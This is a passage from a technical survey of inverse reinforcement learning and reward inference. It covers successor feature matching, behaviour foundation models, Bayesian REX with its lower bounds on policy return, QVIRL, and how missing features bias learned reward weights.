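Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, describe the usual procedure as two nested loops, in which every update of the reward requires a full run of reinforcement learning. This takes a lot of computation, and it can be unstable because each network's target depends on the other. Suppose the runner is too slow. The adversary rewards speed, the runner overshoots the expert's speed, and the adversary then rewards slowness. If both change too much in response to each other, they can oscillate indefinitely. Jain and colleagues used a penalty on the adversary's gradients, falling learning rates and a special optimiser to steady the adversarial methods in their own tests.

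### Successor features

The successor features of a policy are its feature expectations from a given state and first action:

ψ(s,a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ φ(sₜ₊ₖ) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, π ].

Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π), the feature expectations of the whole policy. If the reward is w·φ(s), the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w.

This separates what will happen from how much it is worth. For example, if an action leads to a discounted total of 60 units of distance and 20 of effort, its value is 100 under the weights (2, −1) and zero under (1, −3). Changing the weights does not require a new estimate of ψ, as long as the policy stays the same.

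A network can learn ψ without a model of the dynamics, because successor features obey a recursion: the features expected from now on are the present ones plus γ times those expected from the next state. Temporal-difference learning trains the network to satisfy this recursion on recorded transitions, by minimising

‖ φ(s) + γψ̄(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a) ‖².

Here s′ is the next state in the record, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and ψ̄ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing too quickly. The transitions can come from ordinary runs, so unlike Deep RLSP, this method doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state.

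### The weights that best separate expert from learner

With a linear reward, the adversary's problem has an exact solution. The expert's return exceeds the learner's by w·(μ_E − μ(π)). If w has length at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this difference to

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ B ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖,

and the two sides are equal when w points in the same direction as the gap:

w* = B (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖.

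Jain and colleagues call w* a witness because it shows the difference between expert and learner most clearly. It is found by subtracting one's feature expectations from the other's, so no adversary has to be trained. When the feature expectations are equal, the matching guarantee applies and no linear reward in these features can separate the expert from the learner.

In the earlier example of the runner that stands, jogs or sprints, the expert's expected distance and effort are (1.9, 1.1). Subtracting the values for a learner that chooses evenly among the three leaves a gap of (0.23, −0.23). With B = 1, the witness is therefore (0.71, −0.71), which rewards distance and penalises effort.

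The published algorithm leaves out the normalisation and uses the gap itself as w. Improving the policy under this reward then reduces the squared distance between the feature expectations, because

∇ ½‖μ_E − μ(π)‖² = −(μ_E − μ(π))·∇μ(π),

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. With fixed features, the game has become a minimisation. The exact gradient would weight states by how often the current policy visits them, whereas the algorithm uses stored states from earlier policies, a common approximation in reinforcement learning.

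### The algorithm and its replayed data

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
2. Compute the discounted feature totals of the demonstration and update a running average of them, which serves as μ_E.
3. Update ψ with the temporal-difference loss.
4. Estimate μ(π) from a separate random batch of transitions and subtract it from μ_E to get w.
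5. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher ψ(s,a)·w.
6. Update the features φ.

Step 4 needs its own batch because step 5 multiplies w by a gradient that the algorithm also estimates from samples. If both estimates used the same samples, their errors would be correlated and would not average out.

These steps don't use the expert's actions, since φ depends only on the state. In principle, the demonstration could therefore come from video or motion capture. But state-only features can't directly represent a preference about actions, such as the runner's dislike of large torques.

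Step 4 also has to estimate what the policy would do from the start of an episode, using transitions from anywhere in the buffer. Let f(s) be the average of ψ(s,a) over the policy's actions in s. Jain and colleagues prove that

μ(π) = E[ f(s) − γf(s′) ] / (1 − γ),

even if other policies produced the transitions. The proof gives the transition at step t a weight proportional to γᵗ. The sum over a trajectory is then

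f(s₀) − γf(s₁) + γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂) + … ,

in which everything cancels except f(s₀).

The result depends on those weights. A replay buffer stores every step once, and the published algorithm does not include a step that samples early transitions more often. For an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, uniform sampling turns the formula into

0.1 f(s₀) − 0.099 f(s₁₀₀₀) + (1/1000) Σ f(sₜ), summed over t = 1 to 999.

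This is close to the average of f over the whole episode, so it describes the policy's future from a typical stored state rather than a starting state. The expert's total, however, is computed from the start of the episode, and the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight. Even a perfect imitator's estimate could therefore differ from the expert's total if the expert spent those steps getting up to speed. The good results below suggest that this mismatch does little harm when the behaviour soon becomes steady, as in running or standing. It could matter more for a task with distinct stages, such as fetching an object and bringing it back.

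### Six ways to learn the features

Jain and colleagues compared six kinds of features. In the formulas below, h is a second network that helps to train φ.

- Random features come from a network that never changes after its random initialisation.
- Autoencoder features must allow h to reconstruct the state, so the loss is ‖h(φ(s)) − s‖².
- Inverse-dynamics features must reveal which action led from one state to the next: ‖h(φ(s), φ(s′)) − a‖².
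- Forward-dynamics features must predict the next state from the present features and the action: ‖h(φ(s), a) − s′‖².
- Temporal-distance features place states so that ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ approximates the number of steps needed to get from s to g.
- Adversarial features maximise the squared distance between the expert's average features and the learner's.

Each loss preserves different information. Forward-dynamics features must keep whatever affects the next state, such as the speed of each joint. Inverse-dynamics features can drop anything that actions do not affect, such as the weather in the earlier examples.

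Only the adversarial loss uses the demonstration, so the other five features capture what the expert cares about only if it happens to help with their own training task. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough to express the expert's reward. They write that their experiments confirm this, but the experiments measured only the learner's return. Fitting the known true reward to the learned features by least squares would have been a more direct test.

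### Ten tasks with one demonstration each

The 2024 experiments used ten tasks from a standard set of simulated control problems, the DeepMind Control Suite, with three robots: a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a quadruped. For each task, Jain and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded one demonstration of 1,000 steps. Successor feature matching (SFM) received only the states from this demonstration. It then trained for a million steps, as many as the expert had needed, so the demonstration replaced the reward but did not shorten training. All episodes had the same length, which avoids the problem in Hopper, where agents can be rewarded merely for staying upright.

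The table gives returns under the true reward, averaged over ten runs and then over each robot's tasks. The maximum is 1,000.

| Method | Uses expert's actions | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 |
| OPOLO (adversarial) | No | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 |
| Moment matching (adversarial) | No | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 |
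| GAIfO (adversarial) | No | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 |
| SFM | No | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |

Jain and colleagues report that SFM improves mean normalised return by 16 per cent over the competing methods. Normalised return puts each task on a scale from a random policy to the expert. SFM had the highest return on six of the ten tasks, but the gain comes mainly from the four quadruped tasks. On the other six, SFM's average return is 822 and OPOLO's is 812. OPOLO relies on an inverse-dynamics model, which Jain and colleagues suspect is hard to learn for a four-legged robot.

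A second test gives better evidence of stability. When Jain and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm, TD7, with its weaker predecessor, TD3, SFM's average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and moment matching's from 624 to 420. But removing the adversary did not make SFM reliable on every task. Its returns for quadruped walking had a standard deviation of 178 across runs, compared with 139 for moment matching.

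The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of method:

| Features in SFM | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Forward dynamics | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Temporal distance | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |

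Forward-dynamics features did best on average and on five of the ten tasks. With any other features, the overall advantage over GAIfO would have been much smaller or disappeared. Random features scored 914 on quadruped standing, close to the forward-dynamics features' 942, so a high return on an easy task is poor evidence that training has found the right features.

Later work partly supports the preference for forward prediction. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that predicting the dynamics in feature space is a strong baseline for models that must handle many tasks. But *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison, also for many tasks, in which forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions did better on average than the other features tested, including autoencoders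 and inverse dynamics. Laplacian eigenfunctions vary slowly between states that are few steps apart.

### Is this reward inference?

SFM always has a reward, w·φ(s), which describes the learner's remaining error. In the runner example, the first gap equals the first gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up its gradients, so its weights reach about (2.08, −2.08) by the time the counts match. SFM uses only the latest gap as its weights, so they are zero when the counts match.

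Before that point the weights can have the wrong sign. Suppose the learner now jogs every time, while the expert jogs in eight runs out of ten. The learner's feature expectations are (2, 1), so the gap is (−0.1, 0.1). The current reward penalises distance and favours effort, so jogging, the expert's usual choice, scores below both standing and sprinting. This reward sensibly corrects a learner that jogs too much, but it badly misrepresents what the expert wants. Normalising the weights would keep them from shrinking, but their direction would still depend on the learner's latest mistake, and it would be undefined if the learner matched the expert perfectly.

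The reward also depends on how the learned features are scaled. If we replace effort with distance minus half of effort, as in the earlier discussion of rescaling, the gap for the learner that chooses evenly becomes (0.23, 0.35), and the reward is 0.99 for a jog and 1.23 for a sprint. With the original features, the same expert and learner gave 0.23 for a jog and zero for a sprint. Matching removes the gap with either set of features, but the gait with the highest intermediate reward depends on which set is used.

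Jain and colleagues state that their method does not require an explicit reward. They compare it to direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. Not needing a reward is an advantage when imitating the expert in the same environment. But if the track turns to ice, there is no recovered reward to optimise, and SFM, if run again, would only try to match the expert's speed and effort on the original track.

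Some methods avoid the nested loops and still keep a reward. Chen and colleagues divide them into two groups. Those with an implicit reward, such as IQ-Learn, learn action values and derive the reward from them, which mixes the reward with the dynamics and makes it less likely to transfer. The others, including Chen and colleagues' own method, learn the reward directly. Their method limits each change to the reward so that the expert's actions never become less probable, provided the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward. On simulated robots and a study of animal behaviour, it matched or surpassed earlier methods in imitation and reward recovery. But steadier training does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, because different rewards can still predict the same actions.

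### From a demonstration to a reward and a policy

Behaviour foundation models use successor features differently. They learn a large family of policies in advance, and a demonstration then only has to select one of them. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, build on the forward-backward representations described earlier, which consist of features B(s) and a policy π_z for every task vector z. A second network, F(s,a,z), predicts the successor features of π_z for the features

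φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s), where C = E[ B(s)B(s)ᵀ ].

Each policy π_z is trained to maximise the reward r_z(s) = z·φ(s), so z specifies both a linear reward and a policy that is approximately optimal for it.

Pretraining uses exploratory data and no rewards from a person, but it still trains the policies on many randomly chosen vectors z. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the approach "pseudo reward-free".

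Pirotta and colleagues tested several ways of turning a demonstration into a vector z, including these three:

- **Averaging.** Set z to the average of B(s) over the demonstration. This corresponds to a reward that is high wherever the expert's states are common relative to the pretraining data.
- **Likelihood.** Search for the z whose policy makes the expert's actions most probable.
- **Feature matching.** Search for the z whose predicted features agree with those that followed each state in the demonstration.

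Averaging imposes a reward instead of inferring one, and closely resembles the AverageFeatures baseline from the Deep RLSP study. The likelihood method is much closer to IRL because π_z is approximately optimal for r_z, so searching over policies also means searching for a linear reward that explains the expert's actions. This z does not vanish when imitation succeeds, although different rewards may still explain the same actions.

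The feature-matching method compares features from every state in the demonstration because averages over starting states can hide differences. Suppose one policy stays in its starting state and another keeps switching between two states. Averaged over both starting states, both policies spend equal time in each state, so SFM's comparison could not distinguish them.

The 2024 tests used 21 tasks, with one demonstration each, and scored methods by the percentage of the expert's return they achieved. Averaging scored 69, the likelihood method 68, feature matching 51 and ordinary behaviour cloning 31. TD3-IL, the best method that trained separately for each task, scored 70 but took about seven hours per demonstration. Averaging took less than five seconds and the likelihood method about a minute, excluding the pretraining that each new environment requires.

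The highest score, 77, came from a method that does not infer a single reward. At every step, it sets z to the features of the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration. The method therefore copies one recorded path and may not be able to continue past its end. Pirotta and colleagues knew the true reward of every task but did not report how closely r_z matched it, so the scores are evidence only of imitation.

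### Behaviour foundation models in 2025 and 2026

According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), the forward-backward approach had so far worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) extended it to a simulated humanoid, training their model with motion-capture recordings that contain no actions. The trained model can follow a motion, reach a pose or maximise a given reward, and it performs competitively with methods built for a single task.

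*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. In simulation, a version with full state information and fixed physics averaged a return of 299 on reward tasks. The version for the real robot, which relies on the robot's own sensors, averaged 222 under randomly varied physics and 207 in a different simulator.

Both humanoid models reintroduce adversarial training, using a classifier to encourage movements that resemble the human recordings. The policies in *BFM-Zero* maximise r_z plus a bonus for human-like style, minus penalties for unsafe movements. The vector z therefore describes only part of each policy's objective. If the robot swings its arms while walking, the style bonus may be the reason, but someone inferring a reward from z alone could mistake the arm swing for part of the task.

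The policies also depend on the dynamics they were pretrained under. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* tests imitation from four demonstrations after changes such as heavier bodies, weaker motors and stiffer joints. The likelihood-style choice of z degraded most as the changes grew. The paper's remedy keeps the pretrained model and chooses z for the worst case within a range of possible dynamics. Its stronger version consistently did better and took ten minutes per task, compared with one minute for the standard method and more than five hours for robust methods that train separately for each task. But the demonstrations came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model, so the family probably already contained a policy close to the expert's. The method also compares only actions, so its robustness does not come from finding the right reward.

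In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) study the simpler case where the reward is given. The usual method chooses z by least squares, so that z·φ(s) fits the reward over a set of states. If the features cannot express the reward exactly, the fit can be close overall but poor on rare high-reward states, which may matter most for the policy. Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares solution and adjust z to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states.

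The adjusted reward usually led to better behaviour than the least-squares reward, even though its squared error is, by definition, at least as large. In one set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, the adjustment raised the success rate from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent with forward-backward features, and from 48.1 to 67.3 per cent with Laplacian features. In another maze, the success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent with forward-backward features. The adjustment also helped on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. These results suggest that when the features are imperfect, the most accurate reward they can express often does not produce the best policy.

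## Bayesian REX: a probability distribution over reward weights

A behaviour foundation model reduces a demonstration to one vector z, and maximum-entropy IRL returns one weight vector w. Either can be a poor summary, because very different weights may explain the same data about equally well. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead computes a probability distribution over rewards. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior distribution.

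A posterior does not remove the ambiguity between rewards that predict the same behaviour, such as two that differ only by a shaping term. More demonstrations cannot change their relative probability, which comes entirely from the prior. But we can use the posterior to check whether the ambiguity matters for a particular policy. A policy that does fairly well under every probable reward is safer than one that does very well under some and terribly under others.

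The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A usable posterior needs thousands of candidate rewards, and each one requires solving a new control problem, because the probability of a Boltzmann-rational expert's actions depends on Q*(s,a), the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single candidate for an Atari video game takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

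### Ranked demonstrations

Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), uses a likelihood that does not involve optimal values. Someone ranks the demonstrations, or at least some pairs of them, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each preference:

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = exp(βR(τ₂)) / [ exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)) ].

R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory, and β controls how reliable the preferences are. This is the Boltzmann model with two options. Computing it requires only the recorded trajectories, not a dynamics model, simulator or policy.

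Bayesian REX can learn from bad demonstrations if they are ranked correctly. Brown and colleagues tested this in random grid worlds with four features. Given 30 ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX found policies that fell short of the optimal return by 0.006 on average, as good as those Bayesian IRL found from 30 optimal demonstrations. Given the random trajectories, Bayesian IRL fell short by 3.158 because it assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Bayesian IRL did better when all the demonstrations were optimal. In that case, the comparisons for Bayesian REX had to come from ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour, and it fell short by 0.034.

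### Why each sample is cheap

Bayesian REX works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to turn each state into 64 numbers. The network learns to predict the rankings and also trains on four tasks from the previous section: inverse dynamics, forward dynamics, temporal distance and autoencoding.
2. Freeze the network and treat these numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer, as the features φ(s). The reward is w·φ(s).
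3. Add up the features along each demonstration to get Φ(τ) = Σφ(s).
4. Propose new weights by adding a little random noise to the current w and rescaling the result to length 1.
5. Move to the proposed weights if their posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
6. Record the current weights and return to step 4.

Steps 4 to 6 are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In the long run, the recorded weights are samples from the posterior.

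Linearity is what makes step 5 fast. The total reward of a trajectory is Σ w·φ(s) = w·Φ(τ), so the algorithm never needs to look at the individual states again. Take the runner from the earlier examples, with totals for distance and effort of (0, 0) for standing, (2, 1) for jogging and (3, 3) for sprinting. Suppose that a person prefers the jog to standing and also prefers it to the sprint. With β = 1, two dot products are enough to assess any proposal:

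| Weights (distance, effort) | Return of jog | Return of sprint | Probability of both preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | 45% |
| (0.80, −0.60) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 44% |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 24% |
| (0, −1) | −1.00 | −3.00 | 24% |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 0 | 11% |

If all directions are equally likely beforehand, a chain at (0.71, −0.71) would accept a move to (1, 0) with probability 0.24/0.45, or 53 per cent. The weights in the first row fit the preferences best, and they give a sprint a value of zero, the same as standing still. The third and fourth rows fit the preferences equally well, but one gives a sprint a value of 3 and the other −3. The value of a sprint is therefore still almost completely uncertain after two comparisons, which the best weights alone would not show.

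With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, each proposal takes 768 multiplications and a little arithmetic for the preferences. If every demonstration lasted 1,000 steps, Bayesian REX would process the 12,000 states only once, because its network is frozen. An unfrozen network would have to process them again for each proposal. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

Fixing the length of w keeps the weights from growing without limit, but with learned features the result depends on how those features are scaled.

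### Scores on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game from partly trained agents, and masked the on-screen score. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, so the rankings contained no human error. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the average of the sampled weights and another on the most probable weights. T-REX, an earlier method, learns a single reward network from rankings.

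| Game | Best demonstration | Average weights | Most probable weights | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, though only just in Seaquest with the most probable weights. GAIL tries to match its demonstrations, so it had little chance of surpassing them. In Enduro, a racing game, the average weights led to more than three times the score of the most probable ones. (An appendix to the paper swaps the labels of these two columns, but its separate evaluation of the Enduro policies agrees with the labels here.)

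### Lower bounds and policies that exploit the reward

The samples also give a distribution over a policy's return. The return under weights w is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations, summed here without discounting. Since μ(π) doesn't depend on w, one estimate of it works for every sample. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times to estimate μ(π), multiplied the estimate by each sampled weight vector, and took the fifth percentile of the resulting returns. If the model is right, the true return exceeds this lower bound with 95 per cent probability.

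To test the bounds, they trained agents on the true score and saved them at several stages of training. They also included a policy that never acts. In some games, such a policy survives until the emulator stops the game after about 100,000 frames, so a reward function that gives a small positive value at every step will give it a very high total.

| Game | Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
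|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Early agent | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| | Late agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Early agent | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Late agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| | Trained on most probable weights | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest | Early agent | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| | Late agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

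In Beam Rider, the bound identifies the idle policy as bad even though that policy has the highest mean of the three. It only partly does so in Breakout, where the idle policy still ranks above the early agent. The best Breakout policy also has the lowest bound, probably because none of the demonstrations had reached the upper rows of bricks. In Seaquest, the bound fails completely, ranking the idle policy far above the agents that play. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or only that it differs from the demonstrations, and a high bound does not rule out that the policy is exploiting the learned reward.

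Adding one ranked example of idling to the Seaquest data lowered the idle policy's bound to −578. In Breakout, adding two examples, one of idling and one from the good policy, was enough to rank the two policies correctly. This repair needs little extra data, but someone has to notice the exploit first.

A subtler failure appeared in Beam Rider when Brown and colleagues compared three policies over 2,000 steps. The bound correctly gave the lowest value to a policy that dodged between the enemies' firing lanes without scoring. But it gave 38.1 to the policy trained on the learned reward and 19.5 to the one trained on the true score, which scored more than three times as much. A policy optimised for the samples tends to look good under them, so the bound is least trustworthy for the policy the method produces.

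Other estimates of uncertainty had different faults. Five separately trained T-REX networks gave the idle policy the lowest average return in all five games, but in Seaquest they also ranked the early agent above the later ones. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of one network to imitate a collection of networks, failed to flag idling in three games.

### Sampling the last layer in continuous control

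Atari games provide images as input, but the player chooses from a short list of discrete actions. Much of Bayesian REX carries over to continuous actions unchanged. The likelihood and the bound use only sums of state features, so the sampler works the same way whether a joystick or six torques produced the trajectory. Predicting the action between two states becomes regression instead of classification. However, the Atari scores and the bounds' track record on those games are not evidence about robots.

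*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Zhou and Biyik tested five Bayesian methods on 12 continuous-control tasks, including the two-legged runner, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. One method trains a reward network on preferences and then runs MCMC on its last layer, much as Bayesian REX does but without the self-supervised tasks. Each method received 68 comparisons between 50-step segments. The answers were simulated from the true reward, and some were deliberately wrong.

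Their own method, PreferenceEKF, predicted held-out preferences about as well as last-layer MCMC and took 12 minutes instead of 780. It restricts changes in the network's parameters to 200 directions, found from the path they took during a short initial training run, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear approximation and updates the Gaussian in closed form. The MCMC method must run a new chain on all the data after every answer, whereas Bayesian REX runs its sampling only once, on a fixed set of rankings. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC solves a control problem while learning the reward.

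Policies trained on the learned rewards from a fixed log did about as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. This was true of all five methods, even though some predicted preferences much worse than others, so the returns are weak evidence about the quality of the rewards. A single Gaussian also cannot represent two quite separate explanations of the preferences. None of the methods predicted well when the answers came from a crowd of people who disagreed.

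Work on language models uses a still simpler approximation, a Gaussian centred on the best last-layer weights with the inverse Hessian as its covariance. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this approximation, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the same kind to choose which comparisons to ask people for.

### Inferring values before rewards

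Rankings are not always available. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to ordinary demonstrations and avoid the repeated control problems by working backwards. Finding Q* from a reward is expensive, but finding the reward from Q* takes one line:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′) ].

If an action is worth 10, the best action in the next state is worth 9 and γ = 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. QVIRL therefore learns a distribution over Q* and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

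QVIRL approximates the posterior by variational inference, which uses optimisation instead of sampling. It takes a convenient family of distributions, here Gaussian, and adjusts the parameters to fit the posterior. For every state and action, a network outputs the mean and standard deviation of Q*, along with a short list of numbers that determines how strongly errors in that estimate correlate with errors at other states and actions. Training makes the expert's actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The next states come from recorded transitions, so QVIRL does not need the equations of motion.

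The correlations greatly affect the uncertainty in the reward. Suppose both values in the example have a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the uncertainty cancels and the reward's standard deviation is only 0.9.

In 100 grid worlds with known dynamics, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier variational method, was only 52 per cent, because it keeps a single estimate of Q* and so becomes overconfident. QVIRL was less accurate about extreme cases. On a scale where 100 is the optimal return under the true reward, choosing a policy for the worst 10 per cent of rewards raised the return in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7 and reduced the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9.

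QVIRL also learned to land a simulated spacecraft and drive on a simulated highway from fewer demonstrations than competing methods, which caught up when given more data. On Atari, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, which does not infer a posterior. In the lander task, using the posterior to choose where to request the next demonstration worked much better than choosing at random.

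All these tests used discrete actions, even where the states were continuous. QVIRL approximates the maximum over actions by comparing them one at a time, and its likelihood sums over the same actions. Neither step works directly for a runner with six continuous torques. Bajgar and colleagues checked the intervals only in the grid worlds, so QVIRL's calibration in the larger tasks is untested.

### Uncertainty about a reward and randomness in it

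*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers continuous actions, but the spread of its distribution has a different meaning because the method assumes that the reward itself may vary from one occasion to the next. In one test, running above a certain speed carried a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 70. More data should make a learner more certain of that chance, but it won't make the reward less variable. A wide distribution from this method therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the learner needs more demonstrations.

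The method also uses variational inference. It updates its return estimate, policy and reward distribution in turn, one step at a time, so it never solves a full control problem for a fixed reward. The reward update compares the full distributions of the expert's and learner's returns, not just their averages. With ten demonstrations from a cautious expert, the runner earned 3,469 under the penalised reward, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for behaviour cloning. The estimated and true mean returns had a correlation of 0.92. With an ordinary reward, the runner earned 7,779, well below the expert's 12,175, though it reached about 11,200 with more data.

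### A posterior over weights cannot reveal a missing feature

The samples in Bayesian REX all use the same frozen features and differ only in their weights. Suppose the runner's features are distance and effort, but the person also wants an upright torso. An upright gait and a hunched one can then have the same feature expectations, and so the same lower bound, however many samples we draw.

More data can make this worse if the torso was upright in all the ranked demonstrations, because distance and effort then explain the rankings perfectly. The posterior narrows around the correct weights for those two features, and the bound for the hunched gait becomes tighter but wrong. If posture did vary and affected the rankings, the features would fit them less well. Some robots can detect this kind of misfit, but Bayesian REX has no test for it. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend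 on good features, and they leave detecting missing ones to future work.

In the Atari experiments, performance depended heavily on the features. Brown and colleagues kept the same demonstrations, rankings and sampler, but used the rankings only to infer w, not to train the network. The score fell from more than 5,500 to below 200 in Beam Rider, and it fell to zero in Enduro.

The newer methods only partly remove this limit. PreferenceEKF's 200 directions include parameters from every layer of the network, so its samples can differ somewhat in their features. But the runner's network has about 5,400 parameters, and most changes to them lie outside those directions. QVIRL trains its features together with everything else, but it produces a single network, and its posterior does not include uncertainty about the information that network has learned to discard.

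## Teaching risk: a bound on the harm from missing features

When a learner's features omit something that a person cares about, the weights on its other features change to compensate. Suppose every option has two features, x and u, and the true reward is 2u. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between option A, with (x, u) = (0, 0), and option B, with (1, 1), picks B with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 88 per cent. A learner that sees only x has to explain this preference by x, and a weight of 2 reproduces that probability exactly. The person is then offered a third option, C, with x = 2 and u = −1.

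| Option | x | u | True reward | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The learner predicts that the person will choose C over A 98 per cent of the time. The true figure is 12 per cent.

### How visible weights absorb a hidden feature

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that in linear regression, the error in a visible variable's coefficient equals the hidden variable's coefficient multiplied by the slope from regressing the hidden variable on the visible one.

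For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann model is a logistic regression on the differences between their features, and Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, gives the matching formula. Let the true reward be w₁x + w₂u, and write u = δx + v, where v is the part of u that is unrelated to x. The learner's weight on x is then approximately

(w₁ + w₂δ) × √( 3.29 / (3.29 + w₂² var(v)) ),

where 3.29 is the variance of the noise that the model assumes in each choice. In the example, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2, δ = 1 and v = 0, which gives the weight of 2.

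The number δ describes the data, not the expert. If an expert runner always straightens up at high speed, a learner that cannot measure posture will put extra weight on speed. This does no harm as long as speed and upright posture occur together. On a steep hill, where running fast means leaning forward, the extra weight favours a posture the expert dislikes.

The square root in the formula also pulls the weight on x towards zero, even when the hidden feature is unrelated to x, because the learner treats the variation it cannot explain as noise. In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) simulated choices that depended equally on two independent variables. Leaving one out reduced the other's weight from 1.00 to 0.66 on average. The remaining variable's average effect on the probability of a choice stayed the same, so the learner still predicts well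 for the same mix of cases, but it underestimates how consistent the person is.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that the second treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

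More data of the same kind will not correct these errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation that generated preferences from the true features but fitted the weights using slightly wrong features. Additional comparisons reduced the statistical error but did not remove the bias from the wrong features.

### The hidden part of the weight vector

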